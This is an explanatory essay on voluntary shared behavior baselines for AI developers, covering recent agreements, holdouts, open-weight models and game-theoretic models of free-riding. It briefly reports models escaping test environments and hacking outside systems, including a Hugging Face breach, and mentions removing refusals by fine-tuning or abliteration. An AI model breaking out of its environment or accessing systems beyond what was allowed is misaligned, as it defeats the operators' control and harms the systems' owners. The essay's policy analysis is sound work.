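# Holdouts, Open-Weight Models and Free-Riding under a Voluntary Common Baseline for AI Behavior

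## What a shared baseline is and who has joined one

A behavior baseline for AI is a common minimum set of rules for how AI models act, which several developers adopt voluntarily. Each developer can still set stricter rules for its own models. The baseline has to be voluntary because no single authority has power over every company that builds advanced models. A member is a developer that has formally adopted a baseline or a looser pledge of the same sort, and a holdout, or non-adopter, is one that could adopt it but hasn't.

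Suppose one company trains its chatbot to refuse questions about making a nerve agent. If a rival's chatbot answers them, the refusal may do little more than send the question to another website. The appeal of a shared baseline is that companies adopting the same refusal no longer undercut one another in this way. But some companies won't join, and some may join without complying. Others publish their models in a form that anyone can retrain, after which whoever holds a copy decides what rules it follows. Free-riding means benefiting from other people's restraint without exercising the same restraint, whether by staying out or by signing and then ignoring the text.

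No group of competing developers appears to have adopted a full shared baseline, so the evidence on how one would fare is indirect. It comes from a few 2025 and 2026 agreements about AI safety more broadly, economic models of competing firms, and voluntary programs in other industries.

### Rules on behavior and rules on process

A rule on behavior covers what a model refuses to do, what it discloses (for example, that it is a machine), and what it never does, no matter who asks. A rule on process applies to the company and covers how it tests models before release, who audits it, and what it reports and to whom.

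The same worry can lead to a rule on behavior or a rule on process. For biological weapons, a rule on behavior might be "The model gives no instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen," and a rule on process might be "The company tests whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and shows an outside auditor the results." A company could fully comply with the process rule and still sell a model that refuses nothing. In practice, companies that follow the process rule tend to follow the behavior rule too, since few want to show an auditor a damning result, but the process rule doesn't guarantee this.

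Anyone with an account can also roughly check whether a model follows a rule on behavior by sending it requests, but the testing and auditing that rules on process require happen inside the company, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company or its auditor. Customers notice a refusal and may take the request elsewhere, whereas hardly any notice an audit. So a holdout probably has more to gain commercially from skipping rules on behavior than from skipping rules on process, which may be one reason existing agreements consist mostly of rules on process.

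Individual developers write detailed rules for how their own models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. A shared baseline would be the parts of such documents that rival developers agreed to hold in common.

### Closed models, open weights and fine-tuning

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds to text. Training sets these numbers. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, which gives it its fluency and most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the already trained model further, usually on far less data, and can change how it behaves without teaching it everything again. Many of a model's refusals come from this later training, in which the developer trains it on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals until it also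 declines similar requests that were not in the training data.

Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model in the opposite direction, on dangerous requests paired with full answers, and this may remove its refusals.

Closed and open-weight models differ in whether outsiders hold the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. People can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. Every request passes through that operator's computers, so the operator can filter what goes in and comes out, shut the accounts of people who abuse the service, and correct a fault for all users at once. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The download doesn't include the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall it. A modified version is a copy that someone other than the developer has altered. Most reasons for making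 one are ordinary, such as adapting a model to legal documents or to a language with few speakers, which is part of why developers and researchers value open weights highly.

Many companies have both closed and open-weight models. Google, for instance, keeps its Gemini models closed and releases the weights of a smaller family called Gemma. This complicates describing an agreement's coverage, because companies sign agreements, but who can change a model's behavior depends on the model.

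### The four nearest agreements

The EU Code is the most detailed of the four. The European Commission published this voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to help developers meet their existing duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Code has one chapter on transparency, which covers model documentation, and another on copyright. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable models and covers risk assessment, safeguards, protection of the weights from theft, and reporting of serious incidents. Companies can be fined under the Act whether or not they have signed the Code, but signatories have an easier way to show that they comply.

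About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

The White House accord is much shorter, with one page of text and one of signatures. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developer intends) during training and in use. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work. Third, an independent external auditor checks them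 again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the accord could in principle become more specific.

The accord is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the name used in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump described it as morally binding, but it came with no enforcement mechanism. The original text also had no timetable, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on one in early December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lays it out, based on a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external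 auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Reports disagree about how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan treats the pledges as still voluntary. Without a known consequence, "binding" seems to mean only that a company would be embarrassed to miss a deadline.

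The lists of members also differ on one name. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) and other early reports list xAI among the six, while Stan in December lists SpaceX. The membership had not changed. SpaceX, also Musk's company, bought xAI early in 2026, and in September TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* already introduced Musk as SpaceX's representative at the meeting.

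The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed six weeks later, on November 9, 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France put it together with governments and companies. In the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publication of non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and systems for reporting incidents and giving early warning. Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use, as long as they control its operation. The declaration sets no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the signatories set no shared limits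 on risk.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, the list on Government.nl had nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, but only nine companies, with Sakana AI missing. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, so these differences matter less than a small change in the wording. In the Canadian version, the parties call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also includes "verification". Google and Meta signed neither version, and neither did the governments of China and the United States, although the US Treasury Secretary,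 Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The newest of the four, the Dumfries House Principles, became public in early December 2026. They grew out of a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles III had invited developers and others. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. According to LaCasse, there are ten principles, under which developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stay under human control, and which also cover prudence, fairness and human dignity. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

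The table shows membership by company. "Not listed" means only that a company is absent from the list, either because it refused or because nobody asked it, or for some other reason. The published list for Dumfries House is partial, so membership is unknown for most companies in that column.

| Developer | EU Code (list of August 2025) | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
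|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | did not sign | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | attended, did not sign | yes | yes |
| Meta | refused | yes | did not sign | unknown |
| Amazon | yes | attended, did not sign | not listed | unknown |
| Nvidia | not listed | yes | not listed | yes |
| xAI (later SpaceX) | safety chapter only | yes | not listed | unknown |
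| Mistral AI, Cohere, Domyn | yes | not listed | yes | unknown |
| Others | IBM, Aleph Alpha and smaller firms | none | Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Synthesia; Sakana AI on some lists | unknown |

### How far the agreements govern behavior

Very little of this sets rules for how a model should behave. One clause in the White House accord does, by saying that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects it to a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got into outside systems during tests. The clause is useful but narrow. On a plain reading, it covers a model that strays from what its operators intended. It may not cover a model that breaks into a system because a paying customer told it to, which would then fall under the accord's general monitoring of cybersecurity risks.

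The EU Code does address how models behave, despite its reputation as a paperwork exercise. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to safeguards that prevent their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, which is a rule about output. Its safety chapter lists training a model to refuse certain requests as one example of a possible safeguard. But each developer decides, within the Code's procedure, how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards to use to stay within that limit. Two compliant signatories could therefore release models that refuse quite different requests.

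The Paris Call commits developers more firmly to some measures than to others. Developers "commit" to disclosure, which obliges a company to publish what it knows about its model, and to shutdown mechanisms, which let the company stop the model whatever it is doing. On the removal of a model's safeguards, developers only "acknowledge" the risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They don't commit to any specific action. The clause mentions "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

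Of the four, the Dumfries House Principles are the closest in subject to a behavior baseline, because they promise models that are honest by design, and honesty concerns what a model tells people. But they may also be the least precise. The promise doesn't settle, for example, whether a companion chatbot breaks it by claiming to miss its user. Two companies could both sign in good faith and disagree about nearly every hard case.

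One narrower agreement may go further. At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026, OpenAI signed a Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the charter contains shared principles for safe and age-appropriate AI. Rivals might plausibly agree on behavior first where children are the users, because few companies would want to compete by being lax there. But much of the charter is about research. The contents list of the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) has five parts, of which one contains the common principles and three concern an independent research program and its methods. OpenAI names no other signatory, so it isn't clear how many competing developers the charter covers.

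So the four agreements can serve as evidence about joining, refusing to join and complying. They are weaker evidence about what happens when rivals adopt the same refusals, since none of them clearly commits its members to do so.

### What the absentees have said

Only the refusals of the EU Code have well-known reasons. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers, included measures that went far beyond the AI Act, and would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe. When xAI signed the one chapter, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright part an overreach. Both companies objected to particular provisions. Neither argued that developers should be free of all common rules, though a company with that view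 would be unlikely to say so in public.

Much less is known about the other absences. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were both at the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed the accord. Their companies' reasons for not signing are not established. Dislike of outside testing seems unlikely to explain Microsoft's decision, because six weeks later it signed the Paris Call, which has provisions on independent evaluation. Google's and Meta's reasons for staying out of the Paris Call are not established either. Google had already accepted an external auditor in Washington, and in December it joined the Dumfries House Principles.

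Meta refused the EU Code outright but was the chief architect of the White House accord. According to the reporting that Stan collects, Mark Zuckerberg had the idea, circulated the draft before the lunch, and got Nvidia's Jensen Huang to help gather support. Zuckerberg told reporters afterwards that it was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Meta's record suggests that "holdout" describes a company's position on a particular agreement better than it describes the company itself. A short text with no penalties attracts members because the whole industry can agree to it, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence that the agreement is strict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has pushed harder than most for slowing the development of the most advanced models, also signed the accord and, as Basu reports, stressed that it was only a start.

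### Three kinds of outsider

The word "outsider" covers people and companies in very different positions, and a measure that works on one may do nothing to another.

The most familiar kind of holdout is a commercial rival that declines to join, as Meta did with the EU Code and Microsoft and Amazon did with the White House accord. Such a company sells to the same customers as the members, usually operates under the same laws, and has a public reputation to lose. It chose not to join knowing what the text contains, and it might choose differently next year or if the text were different.

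A developer beyond the reach of the governments involved could in principle sign a baseline, but most of the pressures that lead its American competitors to sign don't apply to it. A laboratory in China has little reason to care that an American president considers an accord morally binding, and the Chinese government did not sign the Paris Call. Whether a developer is within reach depends on the agreement, however. The AI Act applies to companies that place their models on the European market, wherever they are headquartered, so the same laboratory may be subject to European rules even if it is beyond the reach of the American government.

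Another group is the people who alter released weights, who may be hobbyists, small firms or criminal groups. They only need to download a model, not build one, and the developer who released it may be a member in good standing. Organizers have no identifiable party to invite to join, and usually no way to learn how many such people there are.

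## Why a developer joins or stays out

A rule that makes a chatbot turn away some paying customers costs its developer money. Before adopting such a rule, the developer will ask what it would gain by joining the baseline that it wouldn't get by staying out. That gain is often smaller than the organizers hope, because much of a baseline's benefit reaches every developer, including those that never signed.

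Economists call a benefit of this sort a public good because it reaches everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that the members of a group may all want the same result and still fail to produce it, because each of them enjoys it without having to contribute, and one person's contribution hardly changes it. Olson allowed for exceptions. In a small group, one participant may gain so much from the shared result that it is worth providing alone, and the others then benefit without contributing. A group can also offer contributors something that nobody else gets, which Olson called a selective incentive. Organized medicine in the United States, for example, lobbied on behalf of all doctors, but doctors who paid their dues also got help in defending malpractice suits.

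Few companies build advanced models, so the small-group exception might apply to AI. The company with the most customers has the most to lose if the public turns against AI, so it may find some restraint worthwhile even if no other company joins it. Its smaller rivals then have a reason to leave the restraint to the leader.

### What members can and can't keep to themselves

Members can't withhold the benefits of public trust in AI from holdouts. If members' restraint makes people less afraid of chatbots in general, a holdout's chatbot gains too, since few customers know which companies have signed. Holdouts also benefit when a legislature decides not to regulate AI because the big developers seem to be behaving responsibly.

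Members can keep some other benefits for themselves. The organizers can decide who may use a label such as "meets the common baseline". Legal advantages can also be exclusive. Signatories of the EU Code, for example, can prove compliance more easily. Members could also share test data with each other, such as a list of prompts that got around one company's refusals, so that the others can fix the same weakness.

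Such a benefit, which members share and can withhold from non-members, is called a club good. The economist James Buchanan worked out the theory of club goods in "An Economic Theory of Clubs", published in the same year as Olson's book. His example was a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' dues, but eventually the pool gets too crowded.

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski applied the idea to voluntary industry programs in their book *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). The book is about ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. A certified factory pays for better management and an outside audit, and if the program works, its neighbors get cleaner air for free. In return, the factory can use the certificate's reputation with regulators and customers, which uncertified competitors can't. By this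 account, a voluntary program can produce a public good as long as it gives its members a club good. ISO 14001 sets rules on process, as most of the AI agreements so far do, and doesn't limit what a factory may emit.

A label becomes less useful for telling AI developers apart as more of them carry it, even though it doesn't get crowded the way a pool does. Once every major developer has the label, it no longer attracts customers to any of them, and the only remaining reason to keep it is to avoid the embarrassment of being the one company without it. Shared test data could be reserved for members, but safety researchers would usually prefer everyone to have it. The Paris Call's promise to publish non-sensitive results is probably good for safety, but it turns a possible club good into a public one and gives outsiders one less reason to sign.

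### One reputation for the whole industry

In a 2002 essay, the business strategy scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that companies care about their rivals' conduct because an accident at one company hurts the whole industry when the public can't tell its members apart. They called this a reputation commons, after the shared village pasture that nobody looks after. Their main example was the chemical industry, where the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the standing of companies that had nothing to do with it. The industry responded with a voluntary program called Responsible Care. Barnett and King later found that accidents at one American chemical company had tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect was weaker after the program began.

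Something similar could happen in AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several collective action problems, including the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's collective reputation. Three Mile Island was the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. Every developer would gain from preventing such an accident, but a developer that pays for prevention gets only its own share of the gain.

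A company that shares a reputation with the rest of its industry can try to improve the whole industry or stand apart from it, and these aims call for different baselines. A developer with a good safety record might want a strict label that its less careful competitors can't earn. An industry hoping to calm the public and head off legislation wants every developer under the same label, which usually means less demanding terms. The White House accord, which Zuckerberg pitched to the whole industry, looks more like this second kind of baseline.

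### Six developers and a losing bargain

In an invented example, six developers of equal size each decide whether to adopt the baseline. Adopting it costs a developer 3.5 units of money. Each adoption is worth 1 unit to every developer, including the adopter, because it makes the public a little more trusting and a scandal a little less likely.

If all six developers adopt, each gets a benefit of 6 at a cost of 3.5, for a net gain of 2.5. If nobody adopts, each gets 0. But a developer that adopts adds only 1 to its own benefits and 3.5 to its costs, so adopting lowers its payoff by 2.5 whatever the others do. If no one else adopts, its payoff goes from 0 to −2.5. If all five others adopt, it goes from 5 to 2.5. Every developer therefore does better by staying out, and if each follows its own interest, all six stay out and get 0.

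This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. Many people inside the AI labs see their own position this way, at least on the speed of development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, and acknowledged that no single lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Slowing development costs a developer much more than adding a refusal, so the petition is only indirect evidence about a behavior baseline. A rule creates no dilemma if it costs a developer less than the 1 it gets back from its own adoption. Refusing to help with nerve agents may well be such a rule for a company that would lose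 few customers by it and could face ruin after an attack.

For costlier rules, a benefit that only members receive (a club good) can change the result. Suppose this benefit is worth 3 to each member. Adopting the rules then changes a developer's payoff by 1 − 3.5 + 3 = 0.5, so it should join even if nobody else does. Any members-only benefit above 2.5 has this effect, but it has to last as more developers join. If the benefit is customers won from holdouts, it shrinks as the holdouts join, and the last developer to sign wins no one. Legal protection doesn't shrink in the same way.

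### How many members hold together

The example so far assumes that each developer decides alone and that the others continue whatever it does. In a real agreement, members watch one another and may give up if too many leave. Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues published a way to analyze this in a 1983 paper on price cartels. A cartel raises prices by selling less, and a firm outside it gets the higher price without cutting its own sales, so a member may gain by leaving. The researchers defined a stable coalition as one that is both internally stable, meaning no member gains by leaving, and externally stable, meaning no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett applied the same test to environmental treaties in 1994, with countries in place of firms.

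Applying it to the six developers requires one more assumption, that members keep the baseline only as long as they jointly gain from it. With *k* members, each nets *k* − 3.5, which is negative for three members and positive for four. Any group smaller than four therefore drops the baseline, and everyone's net gain returns to 0.

| Members | Each member's net gain if they keep the rules | Each outsider's gain | Would a member gain by leaving? | Would an outsider gain by joining? |
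|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5, so they give up the rules | 0 once they do | no, it gets 0 either way | yes, from 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | no, it would fall from 0.5 to 0 | no, it would fall from 4 to 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | yes, from 1.5 to 4 | no, it would fall from 5 to 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | (no outsiders) | yes, from 2.5 to 5 | (no outsiders) |

A group of four is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining three give up the rules and the leaver loses the 0.5 it was getting. A group of five is unstable because the other four will keep following the rules after one member leaves, so the leaver gets 4 instead of 1.5.

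The outcome in which four of the six developers join is stable and better than no agreement. The six together gain 10, compared with 15 if everyone joined. But each member nets only 0.5, while each of the two outsiders gets 4 for no effort. Each developer would therefore prefer to be an outsider, and a company that says early and loudly that it will never sign may push the others into signing. Having no agreement is also stable, since a developer that signs alone achieves nothing. The four have to join at about the same time, which may be why organizers like to bring chief executives together in person.

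In this model, lowering the cost of adopting the baseline reduces membership. If the cost falls from 3.5 to 1.5, two members are enough to make the baseline worth keeping, so only two join and the other four free-ride. The six together gain 9 of a possible 27. If the cost rises to 5.5, the baseline is worth keeping only if all six join. Full membership is then stable because nobody can leave without ending the baseline, but the total gain is just 3, so a long membership list doesn't imply a large benefit. Barrett reached a similar conclusion about treaties, finding that many countries would join a self-enforcing one only where full cooperation added little to what they would get without it.

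These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the six companies are equal, that they choose only once, and that every company that signs also complies. Formal models of AI competition relax some of these assumptions.

### All or nothing

Organizers could try to keep everyone in with a minimum-participation clause, which voids the baseline unless a certain number of developers take part. If the clause requires all six, a developer that leaves ends the agreement and gets 0, instead of the 5 it would otherwise have gained from the others' restraint. Staying is worth 2.5, so full membership becomes stable.

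The clause works only if the developers believe the threat, and they have good reason to doubt it. If one left, the other five would net 1.5 each by keeping the rules and nothing by ending them, so enforcing the clause would mean forgoing 7.5 in total. They would be tempted to sign a new agreement right away without the requirement for six members. A company that expects this will leave and collect its 5. The threat is more believable in the group of four, because the three who remain would lose 0.5 each by keeping the rules and so have their own reasons to stop.

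Even that threat weakens if dropping a published rule is embarrassing. If the embarrassment lowers a company's payoff by 1 and one of the four leaves, the other three would rather keep the rule at −0.5 than drop it at −1. The leaver gains 3 from their restraint and loses 1 to embarrassment, and the net 2 beats the 0.5 it had as a member. Companies that hate to break a promise are therefore easier to take advantage of, at least when the leaver's own embarrassment lowers its payoff by less than 2.5.

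The rules in a behavior baseline make it even less believable that developers would abandon it if one of them left. It is hard to imagine Google's models starting to explain nerve agents because Meta left, since Google's staff, its lawyers and the public would object. The threat is believable mainly for rules that developers follow reluctantly, such as those that require delaying a release or giving up a profitable feature. So the most serious consequences of a clause voiding the entire baseline are the ones nobody would believe. It would make more sense to apply the clause only to the expensive rules and leave the others unconditional.

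Treaties often have a weaker version of the unanimity requirement that applies only at the start. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This protected early signatories from acting alone, but it didn't stop countries from leaving later. When Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, the protocol stayed in force for the rest. Requiring unanimity also gives each company a veto. That does no harm among six identical developers who all gain from the deal, but a real company that expects to lose from the deal could block it for everyone else.

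### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The two developers that have written most explicitly about their rivals' conduct did so in their own safety policies, which don't require any other company's agreement. These policies mainly cover testing, security and release decisions, so they are the closest thing to a behavior baseline but not examples of one. They include conditional commitments, which are promises that hold only while rivals accept the same restraint.

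OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches the capability level OpenAI calls High in one of these areas, the company won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development.

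A clause headed "Marginal risk" allows for less careful rivals. Another developer might build or release a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may change the safeguards it requires in that area, under three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
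- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it came out. The clause may not survive in its current form. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described a revision under way in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

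Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July 2026, goes further. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ considerably for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic itself promises to extend protections to these models that are at least as strong as its existing ones, which include filters on dangerous requests and controls on access. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't get around the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require a level of security, defined by the research organization RAND, meant to stop state intelligence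 services.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic will move toward the stricter list. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same argument, it will also delay as needed to match their level of risk reduction. If a single competitor finds a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or release. A model would count as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

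The promise to match careful competitors works much like a minimum-participation clause set at 100 percent. One reckless developer anywhere with a highly capable model is enough to end it, even if all the others are careful. The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead doesn't have this weakness, because a developer loses little by holding back when nobody can overtake it. But that promise lapses as soon as Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

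The policies also differ in what happens when evidence is poor, which will be most of the time, because companies know little about one another's internal practices. OpenAI starts from the stricter safeguards and can relax them only with proof that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic starts from a lower level and the stronger safeguards remain optional until there is proof that its rivals are careful. On paper, OpenAI's commitment is therefore firmer, though each company judges for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

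Anthropic's policy used to work more like OpenAI's. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But the policy had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces its history. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing toward catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third, in February 2026, turned the strictest measures into recommendations and dropped the implied promise to pause.

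### Whether such promises are a good idea

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that danger depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark from TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

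The six-developer example also suggests that conditional promises are better at persuading holdouts, because an unconditional promise removes the last developer's reason to sign. If five developers promise restraint no matter what, the sixth gets 5 by staying out and 2.5 by joining, so it stays out. If the five promise restraint only on the condition that everyone joins, the sixth gets 0 by staying out and 2.5 by joining. This argument requires that the threat be believable and that the sixth developer know exactly what would satisfy the others. OpenAI's clause is fairly clear about what a rival would have to do wrong, but a rival would find it harder to tell from Anthropic's appendix what counts as a strong enough argument.

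Honesty is part of the case too. Williams and Freund, who first disliked Anthropic's new policy but later changed their minds, describe three options the company had once it could not meet its own standard. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. OpenAI's first condition creates the same temptation, since OpenAI itself assesses whether weaker safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

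Critics reply that a promise with an exit gives less protection when rivals are cutting corners, which is when people would most want protection. Williams and Freund share some of these worries. A pause by a leading developer would show the world that the danger was serious, and it might push governments to act. A published finding that the risk is too high, accompanied by a justification for releasing the model anyway, won't have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting that Anthropic added to make up for it.

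Trust is also in dispute. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines whether Anthropic broke promises when it abandoned its earlier commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. The policy's text did allow revision, and plenty of people reasonably relied on the headline commitments. If members of a shared baseline intend to reserve a way out, they should say so on the first page.

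The strength of the case for an exit also depends on the type of harm. Relaxing a refusal may add little harm if the refusal only sends the request to a rival's model, but releasing a second badly controlled model can add almost as much accident risk as releasing the first. If each model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and the risks are independent, the second release raises the chance of at least one disaster from 5 percent to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. A conditional clause is therefore easier to defend for some refusals than for rules about keeping a model under control, and none of the arguments for it require treating the two alike.

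### Developers that moved first anyway

Some developers have restrained themselves before their competitors did, which they would not do if restraint always did them more harm than good. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also brought in new monitoring, which Constantin reports adds about 20 percent to its computing overhead. OpenAI took both steps without waiting for a competitor to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to need to slow down.

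Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", in a comment quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. But OpenAI's position was unusual. Its own models had caused the incident, so it stood to gain more than anyone else from fixing the problem and from being seen to fix it. The slowdown was also short, at two weeks.

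Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that by late November the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is consistent with Anthropic's policy, in which the company says it would strongly consider pausing even where none of its promises require it. A company that can resume whenever it likes risks much less by pausing than by promising to pause, and rivals deciding whether to join a baseline can rely on such a pause much less than on a promise.

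Dario Amodei thinks outsiders underestimate the rewards for going first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice soon afterward. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei runs the company that benefits from this story and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete to hire them.

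In Olson's terms, the recruits are a selective incentive that requires no agreement. Amodei also cites a case where others followed Anthropic's lead. The company committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, and the White House accord later advocated similar steps for the industry. It is hard to know how much this example influenced the accord, since the summer's incidents also created pressure for such steps. The recruiting advantage of going first also fades as others catch up, because a practice that every laboratory has adopted no longer gives recruits a reason to choose one of them.

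## What models of competing AI firms predict

Published models of AI competition go beyond the six-developer example, and some let companies change strategy or break commitments. Two of the newest concern how fast companies develop AI and contain no rules about what an AI system may say or do. They apply to behavior rules only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because the temptation to free-ride is similar.

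### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or grows as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

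Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

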